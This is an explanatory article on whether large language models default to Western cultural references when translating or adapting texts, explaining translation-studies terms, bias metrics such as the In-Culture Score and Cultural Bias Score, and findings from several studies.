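# Do Large Language Models Default to Western Cultural References When They Translate or Adapt Texts?

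## What is a culture-specific expression, and what can a translator do with it?

A culture-specific item is a word or phrase for something tied to one culture, such as a holiday, dish, currency, custom or idiom, that has no ready equivalent for readers in another culture. Translators have argued for centuries about how to handle these items. People now also use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to translate and adapt texts. Researchers suspect that these models have a Western default, meaning that they tend to supply or keep North American or Western European references where the task calls for those of another culture. A translator may have good reasons to keep a foreign holiday in a text, so testing for this default requires some terms from translation studies.

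Take an invented sentence from an American children's story:

> Emily's grandmother spent forty dollars on a turkey and two pumpkin pies for Thanksgiving dinner.

Thanksgiving is a national holiday in late November, when American families gather for a large meal like this one. If the new readers are children in Pakistan, the United States is the source culture, the one the text comes from, and Pakistan is the target culture, the one whose readers will receive it.

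In 1988, the British translation scholar Peter Newmark sorted culture-specific items into five categories: ecology (plants, animals, winds); material culture (food, clothes, houses, transport); social culture (work and leisure); institutions, organisations and ideas; and gestures and habits. People who test translation software still use the list. Yao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Machine Translation with Cultural Awareness*, matched it to 18 categories of Wikipedia page to collect 6,983 items, largely by machine. Singh, Patidar and Vig (2024), in *Translating Across Cultures*, applied it by hand to dialogue from the American sitcom *Friends* and found they had to add slang, offensive content, taboo subjects and humour.

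In the sample sentence, the turkey and the pies belong to material culture, and Singh and colleagues' annotators classified Thanksgiving as social culture. Dollars don't clearly fit any category on the list, though they might count as institutions. Even "grandmother" is hard to translate, because Urdu has one word for a father's mother and another for a mother's mother, and the translator has to choose.

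An item is culture-specific only in relation to a target culture that lacks it or gives it a different value. The translation scholar Javier Franco Aixelá made this argument in 1996, and Dukmak (2012) quotes it in *The Treatment of Cultural Items in the Translation of Children's Literature*. Singh and colleagues turned the idea into a scale. Three Indian annotators discussed each item until they agreed how foreign it was to a general Indian audience. They placed pizza, chocolate and coffee at level 1, foreign in origin but common in India, and the study dropped such items from its analysis. Sushi, tacos and beer were at level 2, recognisable but not fully assimilated. Thanksgiving, the rodeo and the kimono were at level 3. Sausage is foreign in India, although it is ordinary in both the United States and Britain.

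An inventory based on origin gives different results. Yao and colleagues removed sentences whose items had no recorded country of origin. Pizza would pass that filter, though an Indian reader needs no help understanding it. Thanksgiving is presumably a level 3 item for Pakistani children too. Turkey is harder to classify because the bird is known, but the custom of roasting one for a holiday is much less so.

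### Seven strategies and two directions

In 2003, Eirlys Davies compared French and German translations of the first *Harry Potter* novel, referring occasionally to other languages, and described seven things a translator can do with a cultural item. The examples below from the novels are Davies's, as Dukmak reports them. The last column applies each strategy to the Thanksgiving dinner.

| Strategy | What the translator does | Example from *Harry Potter* | For readers in Pakistan |
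|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation | Keeps the item, or translates it literally, without comment | The French text keeps "pub" and "porridge" | "for Thanksgiving dinner" |
| Addition | Keeps the item and explains it | In French, Harry asks what a prefect is and Ron tells him | "for dinner on Thanksgiving, an American holiday" |
| Omission | Drops the item | Gravy disappears from the French Christmas dinner | "for dinner" |
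| Globalisation | Puts in a more general or neutral term | "Rock cakes" become "biscuits" in French | "for a holiday dinner" |
| Localisation | Puts in an equivalent from the target culture | "Christmas cake" becomes *bûches de Noël* | "for Eid dinner" |
| Transformation | Changes the item enough to alter the original | The French title swaps the philosopher's stone for a school of sorcerers | "for a cousin's wedding dinner" |
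| Creation | Brings in a cultural item the original lacked | Mrs Norris becomes "Mrs Purr" in Italian | "for dinner, with Kashmiri tea afterwards" |

The distinctions between these strategies are not sharp. When Singh and colleagues defined them for a language model to apply, they classed changing Mentos to paan (a betel-leaf chew) as localisation, but changing Mentos to namkeen (a savoury snack) as transformation. Counts of strategies across thousands of edits are therefore imprecise too. Davies also did not discuss omission on ideological grounds, though Dukmak found that the Arabic translator of *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* had cut food items for that reason. If Emily's grandmother had also bought wine, a Pakistani publisher might well have cut it.

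The seven strategies reflect an older choice between domestication, which brings a text towards the culture of its new readers, and foreignization, which keeps the source culture visible. Friedrich Schleiermacher set out the choice in a lecture of 1813, and Lawrence Venuti gave it its present English names in the 1990s. A fully domesticated version of the sample sentence would give Emily a Pakistani name and her grandmother rupees, and change the feast they attend. A foreignized version would keep the whole dinner in America and require a little more effort from the reader.

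Venuti objected to domestication on ethical grounds, because smooth English translations hide the foreignness of foreign books. Paloposki (2011), in *Domestication and foreignization*, traces how the two terms have since shifted from an ethics of translation to names for strategies, which is how most research on language models uses them. Part of Venuti's ethical concern still applies to translation out of English, though in an odd form. Keeping Thanksgiving in an Urdu schoolbook counts as foreignization, yet it keeps a reference to a culture that Pakistani children already see in films and on television.

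Keeping an item does not preserve its effect, either. The German *Harry Potter* translates "inch" literally as *Zoll*, and Davies objected that this makes an ordinary detail of the original strange to German readers. Similarly, dollars are just money to Emily's grandmother, but in a story set in Lahore they are a sign that somebody has come from abroad.

### What the client wants

Whether a translator should keep "Thanksgiving" depends on who commissioned the text. *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (Suchdev and Lovato, 2026), a study of school maths problems, distinguishes translation, which changes the language, from localisation, which changes the names, currencies, foods and settings but keeps the mathematical structure.

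A newspaper in Karachi that runs an American report on holiday grocery bills needs a plain translation. Thanksgiving has to stay, probably with a few words of explanation, because changing it to Eid would make the report false. Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, apply this standard to fiction as well. Their example of a worse translation turns a pipa, a Chinese lute, into a banjo. But they prefer "speak of the devil" to a literal version of the Chinese saying in which the warlord Cao Cao turns up when mentioned. So even a plain translation may replace an idiom with a local one, but it does not replace an object in the story.

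A textbook publisher who wants the grandmother's shopping turned into an arithmetic exercise is asking for localisation. The child should recognise the shop, the food and the money, and the arithmetic must still work.

Adaptation goes further, and Singh and colleagues follow Newmark in calling it the freest form of translation. It is common in plays, poetry and film subtitles, where the writer usually keeps the characters and central theme but changes the cultural setting. Singh and colleagues say an adaptation should move the text towards the target culture, avoid offence and stereotype, read naturally, and preserve the original meaning and intent. These goals conflict because each replaced reference risks losing a joke. Adaptation can also take place within one language, as in their own test, which adapted text from American English into English for Indian audiences.

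The word "localisation" can be confusing because people use it in different senses. Davies uses it for replacing a single item, while the software trade uses it for preparing a whole product for a market. Dukmak notes that in the 1980s the scholar Göte Klingberg used it for moving an entire story to a new setting. "Cultural adaptation" is the safer general term for any rewriting that makes a text's references suit readers of another culture, with or without a change of language.

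### Four ways for a model to go wrong

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next word or fragment of a word. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and then adjust it using human feedback on its answers. The model tends to use words and references that appeared often in similar contexts in the training text. The user's instruction, or prompt, changes which ones are likely, so mentioning Pakistani schoolchildren makes Pakistani references more likely. If the prompt doesn't specify an audience, the model uses the references its training made probable. In *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) attribute much of what they found to the predominance of English in that training.

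A model asked to adapt the sample sentence for children in Pakistan could reasonably write, "Amina's grandmother spent eleven thousand rupees on mutton and two boxes of sweets for Eid dinner." Eid is a loose match for Thanksgiving, because Eid is a religious festival and most Americans celebrate Thanksgiving as a secular one, but a Pakistani child would recognise the occasion.

A weaker answer changes the name to Amina and the currency to rupees but keeps "a turkey and two pumpkin pies for Thanksgiving dinner". This is retention, in which a Western reference from the source text stays even though the brief called for a change. Retained references are often less conspicuous than a holiday. In the maths problems adapted for Pakistan, Suchdev and Lovato found that "third-graders" had been kept, although such children there attend Class 3.

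Insertion means that the model adds a Western reference the source never contained, such as a bottle of wine beside the mutton. In *Having Beer after Prayer?*, Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023) show the same pattern in a task with no source text. When asked to complete Arabic sentences, models suggested alcoholic drinks even where the sentence mentioned Islamic prayer. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues asked ChatGPT in Chinese and in Arabic to list public holidays, it included Thanksgiving.

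If Amina's grandmother buys "a turkey and two pumpkin pies for Eid dinner", the holiday is local but the menu is still a Thanksgiving one. Such relabelling gives a Western practice a local name, as when models moved an egg hunt from Easter to Eid. A reviewer who quickly scans for American holidays can miss it.

The remaining failure is misattribution, where the model replaces a reference with one from the wrong non-Western country or community. Amina's family might have a Diwali dinner or pay in Bangladeshi taka. Whether a reference is wrong sometimes depends on context. For a Hindu family in Sindh, Diwali would be the right holiday, and Amina would need another name.

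Misattribution is an error but not evidence of a Western default, since both the wrong answer and the right one lie outside the West. The other three all leave something Western in the text, but they are not equally strong evidence. Insertion is the clearest sign, because the model supplied the reference itself. Relabelling shows a Western practice persisting despite an attempt to remove it. Retention is the most ambiguous, because a model that changes as little as possible would keep Thanksgiving in a text adapted for Pakistan and would also keep Eid in a Pakistani story adapted for Ohio. Only a test in both directions can distinguish this tendency from a preference for the West. Retention is a fault only where the brief asked for adaptation and the item is unfamiliar to the readers, so a text adapted for Mumbai can keep pizza.

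### What counts as Western

Studies of Western or English dominance do not all define the dominant culture in the same way. Wang and colleagues use "English culture" as their reference point and assign items to cultures by language. Wikipedia lists Thanksgiving as a national holiday in the United States, Canada, Grenada, Saint Lucia and Liberia. English is an official language in all of them, so the holiday earns a point in an English answer and none in the other ten languages tested. New Year's Day earns a point in all eleven. French, German and Italian cultures therefore count, like Arabic and Chinese, as cultures that English may displace. When ChatGPT was asked for lists of ten items in 2023, an average of only 0.9 items per list belonged to the asker's culture, in both German and Arabic.

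Naous and colleagues contrast the Arab world with Western Europe and North America combined, so a French dish and an American one get the same label. Their place names include about 9,500 from North America and 1,500 from Europe. The labels record which culture an item is associated with, not whether it is foreign to a particular reader. A hoodie is labelled Western and a jellabiya, a long loose robe, is labelled Arab, regardless of what people in Cairo wear. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025) extends the collection into English to compare a model's behaviour in Arabic and English. A review, *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (2025), points out that this later study gives examples of cultural bias but never concretely defines it.

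The count depends on how cultures are grouped. Suppose a model adapts the sample sentence for Pakistan and replaces the pumpkin pies with tiramisu. Under the wider definition, this is another Western reference, but under the language rule the dessert is Italian and doesn't count as English dominance. If the model instead adapts the sentence for readers in Italy and leaves Thanksgiving in, that is a failure under the language rule. A list of only Arab and Western items would miss it, because the holiday and its new readers are both Western.

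## How do researchers measure a Western default?

Some researchers give a model no source text and count the Western references in its output. These tests mostly detect insertion, because the model has nothing to retain. Others give the model a text to adapt or translate and check how it handled each reference. These tests usually start from a list of items in the source, so they detect retention easily but tend to miss whatever the model added.

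### Counting what a model supplies

The simplest measure is the In-Culture Score, which Wang and colleagues devised. They ask a model to list ten holidays, songs, mountains or examples from one of five other categories. Each item earns one point if it belongs to the culture of the language they asked in, and an item that several cultures share earns a point in each of their languages. ChatGPT averaged only 7.3 out of 10 even in English.

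Suppose a user asks a model in Urdu for ten public holidays, and it lists New Year's Day, Eid al-Fitr, Eid al-Adha, Pakistan Day, Thanksgiving, Halloween, St Patrick's Day, Independence Day on 4 July, Bastille Day and Lunar New Year. The first four earn a point each, so the score is 4. Independence Day fails only because of its date, since Pakistan celebrates its own on 14 August. Wang and colleagues checked dates as well as names, so a foreign holiday earns no point just because its name also fits a local one.

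The six lost points come from more than one kind of failure. Four were lost to holidays of the English-speaking world, one to a French holiday, and one to a Chinese holiday, which is misattribution. A list of ten Chinese festivals would score 0, and so would a list of ten American ones. A low score therefore shows that the model neglected the user's culture, but researchers need a second count to see which cultures it drew on instead. Wang and colleagues made such a count for English culture.

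Naous and colleagues looked at the probabilities inside the model. They collected Arabic sentences from Twitter and blanked out one item in each, such as a dish or a name. In 250 of the sentences the surrounding words point to an Arab setting, and in 378 they are neutral. The researchers then compared how likely the model found Arab and Western items as fillings for the gap. For a sentence *t*, with *N* Arab items *a* and *M* Western items *b* of the same type, the Cultural Bias Score is:

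> CBS = (1 / (N × M)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[P(bⱼ | t) > P(aᵢ | t)]

P(b | t) is the probability that the model assigns to item *b* in the gap. The square bracket equals 1 when the Western item has the higher probability and 0 otherwise, so the score is the share of pairs in which the Western item has the higher probability.

Naous and colleagues score each sentence by pairing every Arab option for a blank with every Western one and counting how often the model gives the Western option the higher probability. They then average the scores over all the sentences. In an invented example, "After the evening prayer we sat down and drank ___," the model gives hibiscus tea a probability of 6% and jallab, a drink made with date and grape syrup, 2%. It gives beer 4%, wine 3% and whisky 1%. Two Arab drinks and three Western ones make six pairs. The Western drink is more likely in two of them, beer with jallab and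 wine with jallab, so the score is 2 out of 6, or 33%.

A score of 100% would mean that the model favored the Western item every time, and a model indifferent between the two cultures would score about 50%. That may be acceptable in a neutral sentence, but it is a failure when the sentence has an Arab setting, such as a mention of prayer, where a good model should score near 0. The models' averages mostly fell between 40% and 60% on both kinds of sentence. These figures are better evidence that the models made little use of the setting than of the noticeable preference for Western items that Naous and colleagues describe. A model that scores 45% favors the Arab item more often than not.

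The score also ignores how much likelier one option is than another. In the example, hibiscus tea is the likeliest of the five drinks, so a program that always picked the likeliest would never pick beer, yet the score is still 33%. With GPT-type models, the researchers could use only the words before the gap, so they lost any clues after it. The test also misses most misattribution, because a Moroccan dish at a Kuwaiti wedding counts as Arab and an Indian dish is on neither list.

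Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MAKIEVAL*, object that asking a model to list ten mountains or fill in a missing word doesn't show how cultural knowledge appears in ordinary writing. They ask models for about 50 words on, say, a person from a named country having dinner. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, picks out the dishes, and a program looks each one up in Wikidata, a public database of facts linked to Wikipedia. "Culture specificity" is the share of items that Wikidata ties to the named country. If a story about dinner in Pakistan mentions five dishes and Wikidata ties two of them to Pakistan, the specificity is 40%. The other three could be Italian, Bangladeshi or plain rice, so this figure also mixes insertion with misattribution.

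### Comparing an adaptation with its source

When a model adapts an existing text, the easiest thing to count is how many of the original references have gone. Singh and colleagues did this by subtraction:

> % of items edited = 100 − % of marked items that still appear in the adaptation

Annotators had already marked the culture-specific items in the *Friends* dialogues. A program then searched for each item in the adapted version using fuzzy string matching, which tolerates small differences in wording. String matching is practical here because both versions are in English.

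In the sentence about Emily's grandmother, an annotator might mark four items: forty dollars, turkey, pumpkin pies and Thanksgiving. Suppose a model writes, "Emily's grandmother spent eleven thousand rupees on a turkey and two boxes of sweets for Eid dinner." Only the turkey remains, so the model has edited 75% of the items.

The percentage directly measures retention, but it doesn't depend on what replaced the missing items. Changing Thanksgiving to Christmas would count as an edit, and so would changing it to Diwali for a Muslim family in Lahore. Singh and colleagues warn that the percentage is not very informative about the quality of the edits. Changing only an item's name can even raise the percentage. If the source has children hunting for eggs at Easter and the annotators marked only "Easter", a version in which the children hunt for eggs at Eid scores 100%.

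Insertions cannot affect the percentage, because the search covers only items from the source. Singh and colleagues therefore had another model, Mixtral, list every significant edit. Mixtral listed 12,177 edits by Llama-3 8B, one of the models they tested, although the annotators had marked only 3,192 items in the whole collection. Edits that add a cultural item where there was none get the label "creation" whether the item is a samosa or a hamburger, so finding Western insertions would take a further check.

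Suchdev and Lovato recorded in more detail what happened to each item. Because their adaptations were in seven languages, they used GPT-4.1 to find where each item had ended up and corrected its matches by hand. They then gave every item one of five labels.

| Label | Rule | What could happen to "Thanksgiving" |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved | Same item, same type | It stays |
| Localized | A locally familiar item of the same type | "Eid" |
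| Generalized | A broader item of the same type | "a holiday" |
| Type changed | A different item of a different type | "a cousin's wedding" |
| Missing | Nothing in the translation corresponds to it | "for dinner" |

From these labels they calculate an adaptation balance for each type of item:

> adaptation balance = share localized − share preserved

The balance is the share of items the models localized minus the share they preserved. It runs from −1, when they preserved every item, to +1, when they replaced every item with a local one. If models localize 12 of 20 mentions of food, preserve 5 and generalize 3, the balance is 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35. For people's names in the maths problems, it was 0.957 − 0.041 = 0.916.

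Values near the middle are harder to interpret because three of the five labels don't enter the formula. Mythical characters had a balance of 0, with 14.3% localized and 14.3% preserved. Cooking methods also had a balance of 0, but with both shares at zero. Currency symbols reached only 0.287, although the models preserved just 0.5% of them. Replacing "$" with the word "euro" turns a symbol into a name, which counts as a change of type under the rules, and this probably explains the low balance.

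This scheme labels retained references "preserved", but it gives the same label to words such as "breakfast" and "student", which nobody needed to change. It also counts misattributions as successes. Bangladeshi taka in a problem for Indian children counts as localized, just as rupees would, and Suchdev and Lovato found that error only by counting the currencies separately. Readers can detect relabelling if they compare two labels and notice that the holiday is local while the activity is unchanged. Insertions have no label, because every row in the data begins with an item from the source.

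They also asked whether adaptation makes texts more repetitive, and measured this with Shannon entropy, a standard measure of variety:

> H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here *p* is each distinct value's share of the mentions, and the sum runs over all the values. Suppose four English problems are about Emily, Jack, Sarah and Tom. Each name has a share of one quarter, so the entropy is 2 bits. If the adapted problems use Amina twice and Bilal twice, each name has a share of one half, so the entropy is 1 bit. The entropy difference, adapted minus source, is −1 bit. If they instead use Amina three times and Bilal once, the entropy is 0.81 bits and the difference is −1.19 bits.

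Small samples tend to make entropy look too low because rare values may be missing from them. Suchdev and Lovato repeated the calculation with the Miller–Madow correction, which adds an amount that grows with the number of distinct values. The average loss grew slightly, from 0.206 to 0.250 bits, so small samples don't explain it. But they are still a problem for individual categories. Among groups of five items or fewer, 82% showed no difference, which is weak evidence that the models preserved variety.

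Entropy alone detects none of the four failures. Replacing four American names with two Pakistani ones lowers entropy by one bit, while keeping all four American names leaves it unchanged. The calculation also used English back-translations from Google Translate. If two different Sindhi sweets were both translated as "sweets", the loss of variety would come from Google Translate.

### Asking readers and asking other models

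A native speaker who reads the whole text can notice all four failures, including an egg hunt at Eid. For *Be My Cheese?*, Van Doren, Ford and colleagues (2026) recruited 75 people, five for each of 15 languages, to rate translations of English marketing emails. A score of 0 meant serious failures that would leave a customer confused, disappointed or offended, and 3 meant very good or nearly perfect. The raters scored each email as a whole and then 25 phrases from the emails: four puns, four idioms, four holidays and 13 "cultural concepts", such as koozies, the foam sleeves that Americans put on drink cans.

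Such a score doesn't show what was wrong. A 1 for a holiday phrase might mean that the holiday is foreign to the reader or that the grammar is clumsy. When a model left a phrase in English, the raters marked it "not applicable", and the category averages exclude those cases. An idiom left in English therefore doesn't lower the average for idioms, even though it is about the clearest example of retention.

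Human raters are expensive, so many studies use an LLM judge, a language model that scores other models' output. Singh and colleagues had Mixtral rate each adapted dialogue from 1 to 5 for localisation, naturalness, offensiveness, stereotyping and preservation of content. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-5-nano rate translated sentences from novels on five seven-point scales, including one called "cultural adaptation". That name is misleading here because their instructions allow the highest mark for a standard, accepted translation of a cultural term. A translator who kept Thanksgiving under its usual Japanese name could earn a 7. This is reasonable for a novel, but it means that a high mark is not evidence that the model replaced any cultural references.

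### Do the scorers agree?

For the labels in the maths study, a second annotator independently coded 966 items, and the two agreed on 91% of them. Some of that agreement would have happened by luck. Cohen's kappa removes it:

> κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suchdev and Lovato report a kappa of 0.859, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. With 91% observed agreement, this implies that about 36% agreement would be expected by chance, since (0.91 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) ≈ 0.86.

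The annotators' agreement, measured by kappa, was high by the usual standards, ranging from 0.735 for Sicilian to 0.909 for Bengali, but neither annotator knew Bengali, Italian or Sicilian. Two people can evidently agree on whether a word changed without reading the language, especially if they rely on the same back-translations, though they would then share any mistakes in those translations. The kappa supports the labels as a record of changes, which is all Suchdev and Lovato intended, but it doesn't measure whether the changes suited Bengali children.

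Studies that use LLM judges report a different statistic, Kendall's tau, which compares the LLM's ranking of texts with a person's. A pair of texts counts as an agreement if both rank the same text higher.

> τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

Four dialogues make six pairs. If the person and the machine order five of them the same way, tau is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.60 means they order 80% of pairs the same way, and 0.40 means 70%. Random ordering would give 50% on average.

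Singh and colleagues compared Mixtral's ratings with those of human raters on 100 dialogues, all adapted by Llama-2 70B. Their agreement, measured by tau, was 0.63 for naturalness, 0.60 for localisation, 0.47 for stereotyping, 0.39 for preservation of content and 1.00 for offensiveness. The offensiveness result is weak evidence of agreement because Mixtral's average score for Llama-2 70B was 1.01 on a scale that starts at 1, so probably no more than one or two dialogues scored above 1. Llama-2 70B had also changed the fewest items, so the check doesn't cover the heavier rewriting by the other two models.

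The figures for the translated novels are lower. On cultural adaptation, two professional bilingual annotators agreed with each other at a tau of only 0.42, and GPT-5-nano agreed with their average at 0.39. These two figures aren't directly comparable, because Yuan and colleagues tested the model only after removing the sentences on which the annotators differed by more than two points, which probably raised its score. The model also had a published translation to refer to, and without it tau fell to 0.36.

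Yuan and colleagues also rescored about 1,400 translations with three judge models and compared the results with GPT-5-nano's original scores. For cultural adaptation, tau with the original scores was 0.615 for GPT-5-nano itself, 0.575 for Grok-4.1 and 0.490 for DeepSeek-V3.2. They take this to suggest that the results don't depend on the choice of judge. On this scale, though, the models agreed with one another more than GPT-5-nano agreed with people. If models share a Western default, judges may share it too, and agreement between them would not reveal it. Singh and colleagues make a related point when they limit their validation to India and call for better-informed judges for less well-documented cultures.

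Van Doren and colleagues report that their native-speaker raters agreed less about idioms and puns than about holidays and cultural concepts. They calculated two agreement coefficients that correct for chance in different ways, and the raw agreement is also available. All three measures count close ratings as partial agreement.

| Type of phrase | Raw agreement | Gwet's coefficient | Krippendorff's alpha |
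|---|---|---|---|
| Holidays | 73% | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Cultural concepts | 75% | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Idioms | 74% | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Puns | 76% | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The reported pattern holds for Gwet's coefficient, but by Krippendorff's alpha the raters agreed slightly more about idioms than about holidays. Raw agreement is almost the same for all four types. Gwet's coefficient is so low for idioms because its formula estimates chance agreement at 71% for idioms, compared with 55% for holidays. Puns score below holidays on both coefficients, so that part of the claim is better supported. None of the coefficients is high, so small differences between models on any of these phrases deserve little weight.

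### Who decides what belongs where?

Every measure that classifies references as local or foreign needs a unit of culture and an authority to decide what counts as local. Singh and colleagues used the country as their unit and acknowledge that this favours popular national culture over local subcultures. In Pakistan, this unit hides differences of religion and region. A story that gives a Christian family in Lahore a Christmas dinner is accurate, but a scorer using a national average could easily count the dinner as a Western insertion.

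Language is an even less precise way to divide cultures. Wang and colleagues treat Arabic speakers as having one culture, although Christmas is a public holiday in Lebanon and Jordan but not in Saudi Arabia. They were aware of the problem and left Spanish, French and Portuguese out of a separate test of values and opinions because each is spoken in such diverse regions. But they kept English and Arabic, to which the same objection applies.

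The researchers used Wikipedia to decide where an item belongs. This makes the scoring easy to check, but a score can depend on how they read a single entry. For example, they assign Thanksgiving to English alone, but Canada also celebrates it, and French is one of Canada's official languages. Under a literal reading of the rule, a French list that includes Thanksgiving should earn a point.

Gaps in Wikidata's coverage are a bigger worry than odd entries. Zhao and colleagues can link a dish to a country only if Wikidata has an entry for it, so a model may get no credit for mentioning a little-known regional dish. Naous and colleagues found that Wikidata covered cities, authors and sports clubs well in Arabic but had much less on food, drink and clothing. They filled the gap with items from Arabic web pages and had two native speakers label each item as Arab, Western, other foreign or not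 culture-specific. The speakers' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.927.

Country of origin also doesn't show whether something is foreign to a reader today. Pizza, for example, comes from Italy but may be familiar to a reader in India. Singh and colleagues' annotators avoided this problem by judging foreignness directly. However, they decided together, so there is no figure for how often they would have disagreed individually, and the judgments have to be made again for each new target culture.

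## What do models supply when no culture is named?

The claim that language models default to Western references rests largely on tests that involve no translation. Researchers ask a model for a list, a missing word or a short story without naming a country, so any Western references in the answers come from the model.

### Ten holidays and ten songs

In 2023, Wang and colleagues gave ChatGPT the prompt "Please list 10 public holidays for me" and similar prompts for songs, books, films, celebrities, heroes, history and mountains, in English and ten other languages. They report that ChatGPT's In-Culture Score averaged 7.3 out of 10 in English and 1.4 in the other languages. The nine individual scores they print for those other languages average 1.1, so the gap may be slightly larger than they report.

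The Chinese list of holidays included Thanksgiving, Halloween, St Patrick's Day and US Independence Day, but not the Mid-Autumn Festival or China's National Day. The Arabic list included both Eids, along with Thanksgiving, Easter, Valentine's Day and US Independence Day. Thanksgiving also appeared in the French, German, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean and Italian lists.

Holidays were nevertheless ChatGPT's best subject outside English, partly because the answer "New Year's Day" scores a point in every language. It scored zero for songs and celebrities in all nine non-English languages. The table compares ChatGPT's English scores with the nine-language averages for three OpenAI models, listed from oldest to newest.

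| Request | ChatGPT, in English | text-davinci-003, other languages | ChatGPT, other languages | GPT-4, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holidays | 7 | 7.6 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| History | 6 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Books | 9 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Mountains | 5 | 4.9 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Films | 9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Heroes | 5 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Songs | 10 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Celebrities | 8 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |

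Wang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 suffered most from the dominance of English culture, with an average score of 1.2 outside English, but their detailed scores don't really support ranking it below ChatGPT. Over the nine languages, ChatGPT earned 82 of a possible 720 points and GPT-4 earned 81. The older text-davinci-003 earned 221, so scores did fall from that model to ChatGPT. But not all of text-davinci-003's wrong answers were Western. Its Arabic list of holidays earned only 2 points and included Israeli Independence Day and an "International Health Research Day" that may not exist.

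The request didn't say whose holidays the user wanted, so it is also unclear what a good answer would have been. In English, ChatGPT listed Diwali, Lunar New Year and Bastille Day as well as Thanksgiving, as if the user had asked for well-known holidays around the world. The selection was still heavily American, which is evidence of a default. This doesn't show that ChatGPT didn't know the local holidays, because the average outside English rose to 9.9 when the request named the culture.

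Nobody appears to have published a repeat of this test on models from 2025 or 2026. Later studies have asked different questions.

### Missing words in Arabic

Naous and colleagues tested 16 models on 628 Arabic sentences, each with a gap to fill. In one sentence with an Arab setting, the writer describes hearing the Quran during night prayers at a place the model must supply. For this gap, the researchers compared mosques with Western places of worship. In a neutral sentence, the writer complains about the worst dish imaginable. Average bias scores were roughly 40% to 60% for both kinds of sentence.

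The similarity suggests that the models ignored the setting, but not that they preferred Western items. Word frequency alone could produce such scores. A model that assigned higher probabilities to common words than to rare ones would score about 50% if the common words were evenly divided between the two lists. Naous and colleagues drew 50 items of each type at random for each run, and their lists include both everyday and obscure words.

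Naous and colleagues were surprised that the models trained only on Arabic text also scored high. They suggest that this is because much Arabic text is about Western subjects. Most of the multilingual models scored higher still, which points towards some Western influence from the other languages. But when an Arabic-only model can't tell a mosque from a church after a mention of the Quran, the more basic problem is that it makes poor use of the context.

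### Does the user's language help?

Zhao and colleagues asked seven models, in 13 languages, for short everyday scenes, repeating each request 500 times. When the request named no country, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, often supplied items from the country where people speak the language, such as Turkish items in Turkish and Chinese items in Chinese. Items from China, Italy and the United States also appeared in other languages. Italy and the United States are Western, although an Italian item may just be a dish such as spaghetti. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the pattern is more complex than a general bias towards Western culture.

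This is very different from ChatGPT's lists, perhaps partly because the tasks differed. A description of someone eating dinner calls for an ordinary meal, whereas a request for ten songs calls for famous ones, and the most famous songs on the web are disproportionately American. The two studies also tested different models, so they can't show whether the default weakened between 2023 and 2025.

*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) found that the language of a question was often not enough for models to choose the correct answer for a country. A typical multiple-choice question asked whether George or Sergey was a common name "here". The researchers asked questions in Russian, Turkish, French or Bengali without giving a location, then compared the results with English versions that began "I live in" and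 the country's name. For most of the seven models, the English version produced more correct answers, usually by over 10 percentage points. The gap was 35 points for Gemma 2 9B and 22 for the larger Gemma 2 27B.

However, this comparison does not separate a model's cultural leanings from its ability to read the language. A model that reads Bengali badly will do worse in Bengali whatever its cultural leanings, and the largest gap, 68 points, was in Bengali. A smaller example avoids this problem by asking both questions in Japanese. GPT-4o answered that pumpkins are orange, as they are in America, when no country was named, but green when asked about pumpkins in Japan.

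GPT-4o also declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of the questions about names when the question gave no location. Veselovsky and colleagues count these refusals among the failures to give a valid answer, but declining seems like the right response to a question about names "here" that doesn't say where "here" is.

The most recent evidence concerns institutions, one of Newmark's categories of culture-specific item. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, 60 short phrases about matters such as unemployment insurance. The phrases named no country, and an annotator recorded which country's rules each answer assumed. When the researchers told the models to give a single answer, 74.5% of the answers to English phrases assumed American rules, and 53.3% of the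 answers to Chinese phrases assumed Chinese ones. Changing the language shifted the answers in the same direction for all seven models, whether their developers were American or Chinese. Without the instruction to give a single answer, the English answers often stayed general or compared several countries.

If models treat the language of a prompt as a clue to culture, their default need not be Western. Riabi, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Anthropology of Food*, cite work by Lavrouk and colleagues in which questions in Russian led models to attribute too many dishes to Russian cuisine.

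Value surveys give mixed results. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, Luther and Brown (2025) found that GPT-5 and two DeepSeek models gave answers closer to those of Americans even when questioned in Chinese, while GPT-4.1's answers moved close to those of people in China. But a model's answers about values don't show which holidays or dishes it would put in a story.

Researchers disagree about whether a model should infer a culture from the language of the request. Wang and colleagues marked ChatGPT down for failing to match its answers to that language. Wang and Suresh regard such matching as a risk, because immigrants and international students often write in one country's language while living under another's rules. An Urdu-speaking family in Ohio that asks for ten public holidays may well need Thanksgiving on the list. Naous and colleagues acknowledge that, for their neutral sentences,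 Arabic speakers abroad may prefer references from where they live. Defaulting to the language's home country would presumably suit more users than defaulting to America, but the model would still be guessing which culture the user wants.

### English without a country

English is a much weaker clue to a reader's culture than Turkish or Japanese, since people use it in Lagos, Lahore and Los Angeles. If a model prompted in English writes for an American reader by default, its references will suit the largest group of native speakers but not many other readers.

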